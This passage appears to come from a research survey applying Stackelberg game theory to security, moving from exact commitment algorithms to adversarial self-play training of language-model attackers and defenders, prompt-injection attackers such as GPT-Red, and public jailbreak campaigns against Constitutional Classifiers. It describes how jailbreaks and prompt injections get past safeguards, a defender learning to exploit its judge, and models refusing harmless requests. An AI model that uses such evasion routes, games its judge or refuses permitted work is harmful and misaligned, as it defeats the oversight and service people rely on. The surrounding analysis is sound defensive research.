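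The visible version of the two-round test shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that a successful attack now costs the defender 10 and a caught attack costs it nothing, while the attacker's payoffs remain 1 and −1. The defender reviews round one with probability y(R) and otherwise saves its review for round two. The solver has two plausible attacker plans to consider:

- **Attack at once.** Setting s(G) = 0 requires 1 − 2y(R) ≥ y(R), so y(R) is at most 1/3. The defender's loss is 10(1 − y(R)), which is at least 6.67.
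- **Wait, then attack if the review is spent.** Setting s(W) = 0 requires y(R) ≥ 1/3. The loss is 10y(R), which is at least 3.33.

The defender's best commitment is therefore y(R) = 1/3, with a loss of 3.33. Without commitment, the attacker would have to attack at once half the time to keep the defender indifferent, and the defender would lose 5. The optimum again relies on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour, but reviewing round one 35% of the time makes waiting strictly better for the attacker and raises the loss only to 3.5.

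### Sizes and running times

The table gives Bošanský and Čermák's running times, in seconds, on the search game. DOBSS is the solver from the airport program, applied here to a table of complete plans.

| Method | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear programmes, table of plans | 89 | 7,764 | – |
| DOBSS, table of plans | 122 | 3,067 | – |
| Separate linear programmes, sequence form | 41 | 2,485 | – |
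| Mixed-integer programme, sequence form | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

Only the mixed-integer programme solved the six-step game, and it took 6.3 hours. The game tree has about 860,000 nodes, but the attacker has only 470 plans. Most of the nodes come from the many ways to move two patrols, which add ordinary variables instead of yes-or-no ones.

On random games in which the attacker had 4,000 plans, the programme took 0.225 seconds, while separate linear programmes on a table of plans took more than 80 minutes. The largest random games it solved had more than 10 million attacker plans and took up to two days. A red team with five stages, two possible attacks and two possible signals has about two billion plans, as calculated earlier, so even a modest safety test could be too large for it to solve.

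The programme was also slower when the players' interests were more strongly opposed. With 4,000 plans, it took 0.193 seconds when the correlation between the players' payoffs was −0.2 and 0.410 seconds when it was −0.8. This is a drawback for safety tests, where one side usually succeeds when the other fails.

However, a developer can avoid the hard problem when its payoffs are nearly opposed to the attacker's. Suppose the developer's payoff is always within δ of the negative of the attacker's. The developer can then solve the zero-sum game based on the attacker's payoffs, which needs only a linear programme. If the value of that game to the attacker is v, the resulting strategy gives the developer at least −v − δ. No commitment can hold the attacker below v, so none can give the developer more than −v + δ. The developer's payoff from the simpler method is therefore at most 2δ below what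 the best commitment would give.

### Why the general problem is hard

In a zero-sum game, the defender only has to minimise the attacker's best payoff, whichever response achieves it, but in a general-sum game the defender also has to choose which response to encourage. A threat that leads the attacker to respond as the defender wants in one part of the tree can also make the attacker avoid that part.

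Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, uses this conflict to prove that the problem is NP-hard. The proof turns the knapsack problem into a game. In the knapsack problem, each item i has a value vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most W.

The attacker can stop immediately, in which case it loses W and the defender gets 0. If it continues, a chance move picks one of N branches with equal probability, one for each item. In branch i, the attacker can accept a deal in which the defender gains N·vᵢ and the attacker loses N·wᵢ. If it refuses, the defender gets 0 and chooses whether the attacker loses nothing or N·wᵢ.

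If the defender commits to punishing refusal with certainty, the attacker accepts, because the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. A weaker threat would not be enough. The defender must therefore choose the branches in which to make this threat. On average, the threats earn the defender the sum of the vᵢ for those branches and lower the attacker's payoff by the sum of the wᵢ. If the attacker's loss exceeds W, the attacker stops at the start. The best commitment therefore solves the knapsack problem. With values of 10, 7 and 7, weights of 5, 4 and 4 and a limit of 8, the defender should give up the deal worth 10 and make the other two threats, for a payoff of 14.

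Both players can see everything in this game, so chance moves alone can make the problem hard. Letchford also proves that the problem is NP-hard in games with hidden information and no chance moves. Bošanský and Čermák's programme is proportional in size to the game tree, and all its integer variables are yes-or-no choices. The problem is therefore no harder than the knapsack problem, and both are NP-complete.

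### Cases with fast algorithms

If the players see every move and there are no chance moves, Letchford's algorithm finds the best commitment in polynomial time. It works from the leaves to the root, recording which pairs of payoffs the defender can achieve from each position. Where the defender moves, the defender can randomise over the pairs available from the next positions. Where the attacker moves, the algorithm discards any pair that gives the attacker less than it could guarantee itself with a different move, even if the defender punished that move.

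Adding chance moves makes the game NP-hard to solve exactly, but it can still be approximated well. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) round the defender's payoffs to a grid, much as standard methods do for the knapsack problem. Their algorithm comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum in time proportional to 1/ε³. They also show that simultaneous moves make the exact problem NP-hard even without chance moves, and leave open whether a similar approximation exists there.

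Sometimes several paths lead to the same position, and a graph that merges them is much smaller than the full tree. Finding the best mixed commitment on such a graph is NP-hard if the defender must act the same way at a position regardless of how play reached it. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, give the defender a small public memory, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. The defender uses the memory to recommend moves to the attacker. If the attacker disobeys, the memory switches permanently to a "red flag" state, in which the defender does whatever hurts the attacker most. This works only if both players always see the current position, and chance moves make the problem NP-hard even with the memory.

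### Sending signals to the attacker

Recommendations can also raise the defender's payoff. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the attacker can leave at the start with a payoff of 2. If it stays, it chooses between two branches, and the defender's later moves determine which is better for the attacker. The defender can steer the attacker left, which gives the defender 2 and the attacker 1, or right, which gives the defender 1 and the attacker 3.

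The defender prefers the left branch, but the attacker would rather leave than accept a payoff of 1 there. An ordinary commitment therefore has to favour the right branch, which gives the defender 1. With signals, the defender can wait until the attacker has stayed, toss a coin to choose which branch to recommend, and commit to punishing disobedience. The attacker then expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2, just enough to make it stay, and the defender expects 1.5.

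Signals make the problem easier because they let the defender randomise between any two outcomes it could bring about without them, which makes the set of achievable payoffs convex. The table shows how the difficulty changes.

| Type of game tree | Ordinary commitment | Commitment with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Players see every move, no chance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Players see every move, with chance | NP-hard, can be approximated | Polynomial |
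| Simultaneous moves, otherwise open | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | Polynomial |

The last row comes from *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses signals as a step in the calculation, so the real defender never has to send any. Its linear programme has a variable for each relevant pair of sequences, giving the probability that the defender plays one and recommends the other to the attacker. The programme requires that the attacker never gain by ignoring a recommendation.

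An ordinary commitment is the special case in which the defender always recommends the same move at each information set, so the optimum with signals is at least as good for the defender as the best ordinary commitment. If the solution never recommends two different moves at the same information set, it is already an ordinary commitment and the search can stop.

Otherwise, one version of the algorithm takes the earliest information set with conflicting recommendations. For each move there, it solves a linear programme in which the defender must recommend that move. It repeats this where new conflicts appear, and abandons any branch whose optimum is worse than the best ordinary commitment found so far. Another version adds yes-or-no variables only at the information sets with conflicts.

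Čermák and colleagues compared these methods with the 2015 programme on 844 random games with between 300,000 and 3 million attacker plans. The branching version solved 69% of them within a second, though its slowest game took 773 seconds. The version that adds yes-or-no variables at every conflict solved 62% within a second and never took longer than 57 seconds. The 2015 programme solved only two games within a second and took up to 2.5 hours.

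The speed-up was smaller on the six-step search game, where the running time fell from 11.7 hours to about 3. The attacker has few sequences in that game, so the older programme has few yes-or-no variables, while the new one is slowed by having a variable for each pair of sequences. When a game has both chance moves and hidden information, a modified linear programme still gives an upper bound, and the algorithm still finds the best ordinary commitment.

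Exact methods are too slow for larger games. Karwowski and Mańdziuk gave each method 200 hours, and neither the 2015 programme nor the signal-based one solved any search game with around 10 million nodes. Their own method samples attacker plans and adjusts the defender's strategy until the sampled plan is the attacker's best response. It came close to the optimum on games where they could check it, and handled games with a billion nodes in 8 gigabytes of memory, but it does not guarantee how good its answer is.

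### Uncertain payoffs and short-sighted attackers

All these methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) assumes only that the defender knows a range for each payoff, and looks for the commitment that gives the defender the best result in the worst case. Its programme calculates the values of the attacker's moves twice, once with every payoff at the top of its range and once with every payoff at the bottom. A move might be the attacker's best if its highest possible value exceeds the lowest possible value of every alternative. The defender then plans as if the attacker will choose whichever of these moves is worst for the defender.

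The robust programme's size is of the same order as the original's. On a five-step search game with about 88,000 nodes, it took 24 to 64 seconds, compared with 13 for Bošanský and Čermák's programme. The three destinations were worth 5, 10 and 3 to the attacker, and the defender earned 1 for a capture. The researchers then changed the destinations' values without telling the defender. The table shows the defender's expected payoff if the ranges are right, and the worst result when each value was wrong by up to 1, 2 or 3.

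| Error in the values | No range | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Up to 1 | 0.474 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Up to 2 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Up to 3 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.667 |

A defender that fully trusted its estimates of what the attacker wants could lose almost half its expected payoff when those estimates were wrong by 1. Using a range of width 2, which allows for errors of 1 in either direction, prevented that loss. But when the errors reached 2, a defender using that range did worse than one using no range. A developer who is unsure what an attacker wants should therefore choose wide ranges, since going from width 2 to width 4 lowered the expected payoff by only 0.021 here.

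Kroer and colleagues also study attackers that look only a few steps ahead and use a rough score to judge the positions they reach. The programme for this case adds a separate set of best-response constraints at each of the attacker's information sets, because the attacker makes a new short plan every time it moves.

In a small poker game with two kings and two jacks, the committed player knew its opponent's scores almost exactly and won 1.35 per hand from an opponent that looked one step ahead, and 0.67 from one that looked two steps ahead. When it allowed for ten times as much uncertainty about those scores, its guaranteed winnings hardly changed against the one-step opponent but fell to 0.05 against the two-step one. The further ahead an attacker looks, therefore, the more accurately a defender must model it to exploit its short-sightedness.

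### Honeypots in a computer network

Defenders of computer networks face a similar tracking problem. Many organisations manage their accounts, computers and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. An intruder who takes over one account can often use its permissions to take over others, and eventually the whole system. An attack graph shows these possible steps as links. Along the way, defenders can place honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user needs to touch.

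*Catch Me if You Can* (2023) models honeypot placement as a Stackelberg game with two types of attacker, one that can recognise honeypots and one that can't. The defender uses a mixed-integer programme to minimise the average chance that an attacker reaches its target. Real networks change constantly, and the best placement for one snapshot did badly on later ones. The method therefore groups similar snapshots and plans for a representative of each group. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reports that the programme scales well to a graph with about 100,000 nodes and a million links.

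These are nodes in a network, not in a game tree, so the figures are not comparable with those for the search game. The defender's task is also simpler, because it places its honeypots before the attack and does not react to the intruder. *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information* (Durkota, Lisy and colleagues, 2015) is closer to the search game. Its defender can place honeypots at random in a general-sum game with hidden information, but the solutions are only approximate.

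## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Nobody can list everything a user might type to a chatbot, whereas the defender of a computer network can list every account an intruder might take over. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different 20-token messages, and each is a separate branch at the attacker's first move. By comparison, heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets.

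Grouping similar messages into classes would shrink the tree, but exact wording often determines the success of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Several research groups have therefore kept the wording and given up on an exact solution. They train language models to play attacker and defender using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards.

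### A small game among trained models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first paper to describe red-teaming a language model as a game with several turns. In its Red Team Game, the attacker and the defender take turns writing a sentence for a fixed number of rounds, and a separate model scores each of the defender's replies. The attacker gains an amount c from the defender for each toxic reply and loses d to the defender for each harmless one, so the game is zero-sum. It also has perfect recall, because both sides see the whole conversation, so only its size rules out the sequence form. Counterfactual regret minimisation is also impractical, because it would have to search the whole vocabulary at every step of every sentence.

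Ma and colleagues instead use policy-space response oracles, a method that treats a whole trained model as a single move:

1. Start with one attacker model and one defender model.
2. Let every attacker play every defender, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a zero-sum game, which gives each side a mixture of its models.
4. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
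5. Add both to the table and go back to step 2.

The game with two safeguards illustrates this. Suppose the attacker starts with only disguised requests and the defender with only the input filter, so attacks succeed 80% of the time. The defender's best response is the output check, which cuts the rate to 20%, while the attacker has nothing better against the filter. The table now holds one attack and two safeguards, and the solution is to run the output check every time, with a value of 0.2. In the next round the attacker finds disguised answers, which succeed 60% of the time against that defence. Once both attacks are in the table, the solution is the same mixture as before, with a value of 0.4, and neither side can improve on it.

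Halfway through, the table gave a value of 0.2 for a defence that loses 0.6 to the best attack against it. Only the search for a new attack exposed the error. With language models, that search is a training run, which can miss the best attack.

An attacker can also keep finding the same kind of attack. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier attacker, trained against a fixed defender, whose prompts were 55% about stealing and 23% about killing. They therefore add a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers. They prove that the method approaches a Nash equilibrium if the bonus fades to zero, but the proof assumes that each training run finds the best response. In experiments with three-billion-parameter models, they track exploitability across iterations. They can test a mixture only against the responses they manage to train, so its true exploitability could be higher.

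The result is a mixed strategy in the original sense, because a developer would draw one of several defender models at random at the start of each conversation. Each of the later methods produces a single defender.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays against itself, with different instructions for each role and without the table or the collection of models. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or a harmless request and rewrites it so that the harmful one looks innocent or the harmless one looks suspicious. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and answers it. In both roles, it reasons privately before it writes. The game ends after the defender's answer, so the attacker has no second stage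 in which to use what it has learnt.

A judge model, WildGuard, checks whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The table shows the defender's total.

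| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + r | h − r | −h − r |
| Harmless | h − r | h + r | r − h |

The attacker gets the negative of this. Both models also get smaller rewards for using the right format, and the attacker gets one for keeping the original intent. These smaller rewards are not zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 86.4% of the time before training and 48.9% after. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. Both models became only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests phrased to look harmful. Qwen answered 97.9% of these, down from 99.2%, and Llama answered 93.6%, down from 98.4%.

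*Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, reports a headline result of up to 95% fewer harmful outputs with 5% more refusals. Llama's failure rate on plain harmful requests fell by about that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests remain much harder to stop.

Training the attacker and defender together did help both. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, disguised requests succeeded 50.5% of the time after the defender trained on a fixed set of attacks and 37.2% after self-play.

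### Why a defender at equilibrium is safe

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem: if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In the simplified game behind it, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt.
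2. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
4. Against that attacker, a defender that refused everything would get 0.
5. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The dangerous prompt need not be one that the attacker actually sends at equilibrium. It is enough that the attacker could send it.

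Step 2 works only if the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose there are two prompts. The best response to the first is a refusal, worth 0. The second has a helpful answer worth 1, but the defender gives it only half the time and otherwise gives an unsafe answer worth −1, for an average of 0. If the attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender refuses it, the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second, and the defender gains nothing by improving its response to a prompt it never receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would respond unsafely to the second prompt half the time.

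*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a refusal or some other fallback always scores at least 0, a defender that sometimes gave an unsafe response could gain by giving the fallback instead. This proof is shorter and stronger, and it does not use the attacker's strategy. It depends on the assumption that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, which training on sampled prompts cannot confirm.

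### What training leaves unproved

Both proofs require a safe response that scores at least as well as the threshold. In Self-RedTeam's payoffs, this depends on the weights r and h. If r is larger than h, refusing a harmless request scores below zero, and a harmful answer to a request the judge considers harmless scores above zero. The theorem's premises hold only if h is larger than r.

Liu and colleagues also suggest treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies are allowed, including a ban on refusing harmless requests, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But step 4 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the ban excludes. They would have to assume separately that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. However, *Reflections and Fragments* proves that without some reward for helpfulness, refusing everything can be optimal.

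"Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the judge. Three research groups, each using a different judge, measured attack success rates of 86.4%, 70.1% and 69.6% on the original Qwen2.5-7B with disguised requests from WildJailbreak. Other differences between their tests may explain part of the spread. To check whether their model had merely learnt to score well with WildGuard, Liu and colleagues trained another copy with a different judge. That copy was still safer than the original when scored by WildGuard.

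The biggest gap is that Liu and colleagues prove a property of equilibria but, as they acknowledge, not that training reaches one. Their results show that it did not. At an equilibrium with a correct judge, no attack would work, yet nearly half of the disguised requests still got through to Qwen2.5-7B. During training, the defender's rate of harmless responses had levelled off near 100% against its own attacker. It had learnt to beat that attacker, which was far from the strongest possible one.

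There is also no reason to expect the latest model to be the safest, just as the latest strategy in counterfactual regret minimisation can be far easier to exploit than the average strategy.

### Rewards that are not opposed

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvGame, in which the attacker and the defender are separate models whose payoffs are not opposite. The attacker again rewrites harmful and harmless requests. The defender should help with the harmless requests and deflect the harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker is trained to make the defender help with the harmful requests and deflect the harmless ones.

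This differs from a zero-sum game when the defender does neither. The table gives simplified scores for a harmful request.

| Response | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With zero-sum scores, the attacker gets as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, and gibberish may be easier to provoke. Paulus and colleagues argue that such an attacker teaches the defender little. The objection is sound for these scores but weaker against Self-RedTeam, whose judge would probably label gibberish a harmless answer. The attacker would then get r − h for gibberish and h + r for a harmful answer.

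AdvGame's judge also picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. Training is steadier because AdvGame generates the training text using a running average of each model's recent weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next table shows the separate effects of these choices on Qwen2.5-7B, measured by the percentage of successful attacks on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests.

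| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| AdvGame with scores instead of comparisons, trained by a standard method | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Full AdvGame, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Full AdvGame, responses judged one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| Full AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 |

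The third row is the version closest to Self-RedTeam, apart from its separate models and general-sum payoffs. Those two changes together may have cut the rate on WildJailbreak by almost half, but made little difference on HarmBench. Comparing responses and averaging weights mattered at least as much. When the judge rated responses one at a time, the rewards during training looked better while the model became less safe, which suggests it had learnt to exploit the judge.

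The minimax theorem no longer applies once payoffs are not zero-sum, but Paulus and colleagues still find a unique equilibrium. Their training penalises each model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β of 0.1. Under such a penalty, the best defender's probability for each response is the original probability multiplied by e raised to the power (reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a safe response earns 1 more than an unsafe one, the odds of the unsafe response fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The odds never reach zero, so even an exact equilibrium of this game would not meet the standard of the safety theorem.

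AdvGame's uniqueness argument also assumes that the defender's best response does not depend on the attacker's strategy. This is true if the prompt reveals whether the original request was harmful. But if a student and a poisoner can send the same words, the best response depends on how often each of them does so. The sequence form represents this by grouping the two cases into one information set, which AdvGame's argument omits.

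### Two roles in one set of weights

Another reason Paulus and colleagues use separate models is that the ability to write good attacks on request makes a model unsafe to deploy. Conversely, safety-trained Llama refused to write attacks at all, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker.

Wen and colleagues add that the two roles' rewards push the weights they share in different directions. Each reward produces a gradient, the change to the weights that would raise that reward fastest. If an update that improves the attacks also makes harmful answers more likely, the defender's next update has to undo part of that change.

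*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in both roles, with rewards that add up to 1. If R is the defender's reward, the attacker gets 1 − R. Weighting the attacker's reward by λ and adding the defender's gives λ + (1 − λ)R. For any λ below 1, this sum rises with R, so training the model simply to maximise it would not encourage strong attacks. The training therefore has to credit each role's text with that role's own reward. Liu and colleagues likewise had to normalise the rewards separately for each role.

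After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks by PAIR, a program that keeps refining a prompt in response to the model's answers, fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. However, they trained only on harmful goals and gave the top reward for a refusal or a safe redirection, so the payoffs did not discourage the defender from refusing everything.

MAGIC, like AdvGame, uses separate models for attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, then alternate between training the defender against a frozen attacker and the attacker against a frozen defender. The payoffs are much like Self-RedTeam's. The table compares the three methods on WildJailbreak, with percentages before and after training, as measured by the judge the researchers chose.

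| Method and model | Judge | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3Guard | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B | WildGuard | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| AdvGame, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 58.6 → 6.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 |
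| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3Guard | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks, but its Llama model refused or failed to help with three in ten harmless requests that looked suspicious. MAGIC's main advantage may be that it avoids such refusals. Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful requests with no attacker, and only 12.7% of disguised attacks succeeded against it, fewer than with MAGIC. But that model answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests.

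Adapters keep the roles apart using less memory than separate models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. A common type, called LoRA, learns two thin matrices whose product is added to a layer's original weight matrix. If the original matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices are 64 numbers wide, the thin matrices together contain about 3% as many numbers as the original. With one adapter for each role, training the attacker does not change the defender's weights, and a developer can release the defender's adapter alone.

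*Reflections and Fragments* uses this method in conversations of several turns, with three frozen models. Both roles improved, and the defenders also did better against attacks with goals that were not in their training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also gives each role an adapter, and switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. It uses the defender checkpoint from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, since further training risks fitting the defender to one attacker's narrow range of attacks.

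Every comparison with Self-RedTeam changes something besides whether the attacker and defender share weights, so it is hard to say how much harm the conflict does. The case for keeping attack skills out of a public model does not depend on the amount of harm.

### GPT-Red

The largest training run of this kind is probably the one behind OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In each scenario, the attacker controls one thing, such as an email, part of a web page or the output of a tool. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again.

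OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. A defender that stops work therefore loses reward even though the attack has failed, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

In new scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also took control of a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

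OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own private reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the new model 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reports that its tests found no loss of ability and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests, but it gives no figure for refusals.

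The 0.05% is a success rate for an attacker whose training ended before GPT-5.6 learnt to resist it. To estimate exploitability, OpenAI would have to freeze GPT-5.6 and train GPT-Red against it again. The new attacker might do no better, or it might find a weakness that the old one's training gave it no incentive to find.

### Searching the tree near one conversation

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu instead leave the chatbot's weights unchanged and build part of the game tree during the conversation. In each round the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both. In principle the defender could work backwards from the last round to find its best response at every point, but the tree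 is too large.

Their program therefore samples the tree with a method from robot motion planning. It picks a random candidate prompt, finds the most similar prompt already in the tree, and writes a new one that lies between the two in meaning. If the chatbot responds safely, the branch can grow further. If it refuses, the branch ends. If the prompt succeeds, the program records a jailbreak.

The defence, called the Purple Agent, runs this search on itself. After each safe response, it tries prompts that an attacker might send next and stores those that would succeed, along with any that have already succeeded in the real conversation. It then blocks every new prompt within a fixed distance of a stored one, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means identical.

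This policy is deterministic. In the theory, the defender chooses a single best response, and the program applies a fixed rule about distance. That doesn't hurt the defender in a game of perfect information, but a real attacker that worked out the rule could keep rewording a prompt until it fell just outside the blocked region.

The table shows the average number of jailbreaks in 100 queries by an attacker that concentrates on promising branches.

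| Model | No defence | Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence rarely interferes with ordinary use, but the experiments do not count refusals of harmless requests. They describe the defended state as a local equilibrium, in which the average success rate of nearby prompts is below some small ε. A low average does not rule out a successful attack, because the attacker can use the best nearby prompt. If one nearby prompt in a hundred works, the average is 0.01, but an attacker that finds it can succeed every time.

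### Lower and upper bounds on exploitability

Every attack success rate in these experiments is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. AdvGame shows that this bound can be loose. With ten attempts at each harmful goal, its trained attacker succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender on 11.3% of the goals in HarmBench. GCG, a program that uses the defender's gradients to find effective strings of characters, succeeded on 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues had designed their defence for attacks in readable language, so their game leaves out attacks like GCG.

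MAGIC's Qwen model looks strong against the fixed attacks in WildJailbreak, but the adaptive program AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it on 54.7% of harmful goals. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked on 85.4% of the goals, down from 94.9% before training.

None of these methods produces an upper bound that anyone could check without trusting the training process, as a sequence-form solution would. A developer could get such a bound for a smaller game by treating a handful of trained attackers and safeguards as the available moves, measuring how often each attack succeeds at each stage, and solving the resulting game tree. The bound would cover every way of combining and timing those attacks, but not attacks that training had failed to find.

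## Guarded chatbots under repeated attack

Some AI developers pay outsiders to attack a guarded chatbot and publish the results, so there is data on how many attempts it takes to get past the safeguards. The best-documented campaigns tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One screens the user's request, and the other screens the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off at any point.

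The campaigns looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

### Three campaigns

For the first campaign, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of them took an active part. The reward was up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the prototype answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though this figure relies partly on their own reports and could be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it hardly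 practical as a product.

The second campaign, open to the public, ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Visitors tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. (The count seems to include only people who passed the first level.) Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal.

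Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for every hour spent by all participants combined. On the same basis, payments to the invited testers came to about $20 an hour. A well-funded attacker could spend far more.

The defence had changed by the third campaign, after further testing exposed attacks that worked because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that read the request and the answer together. In the final version, a check on the chatbot's internal activity that takes very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table compares this version with three earlier systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the chatbot to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded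 model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
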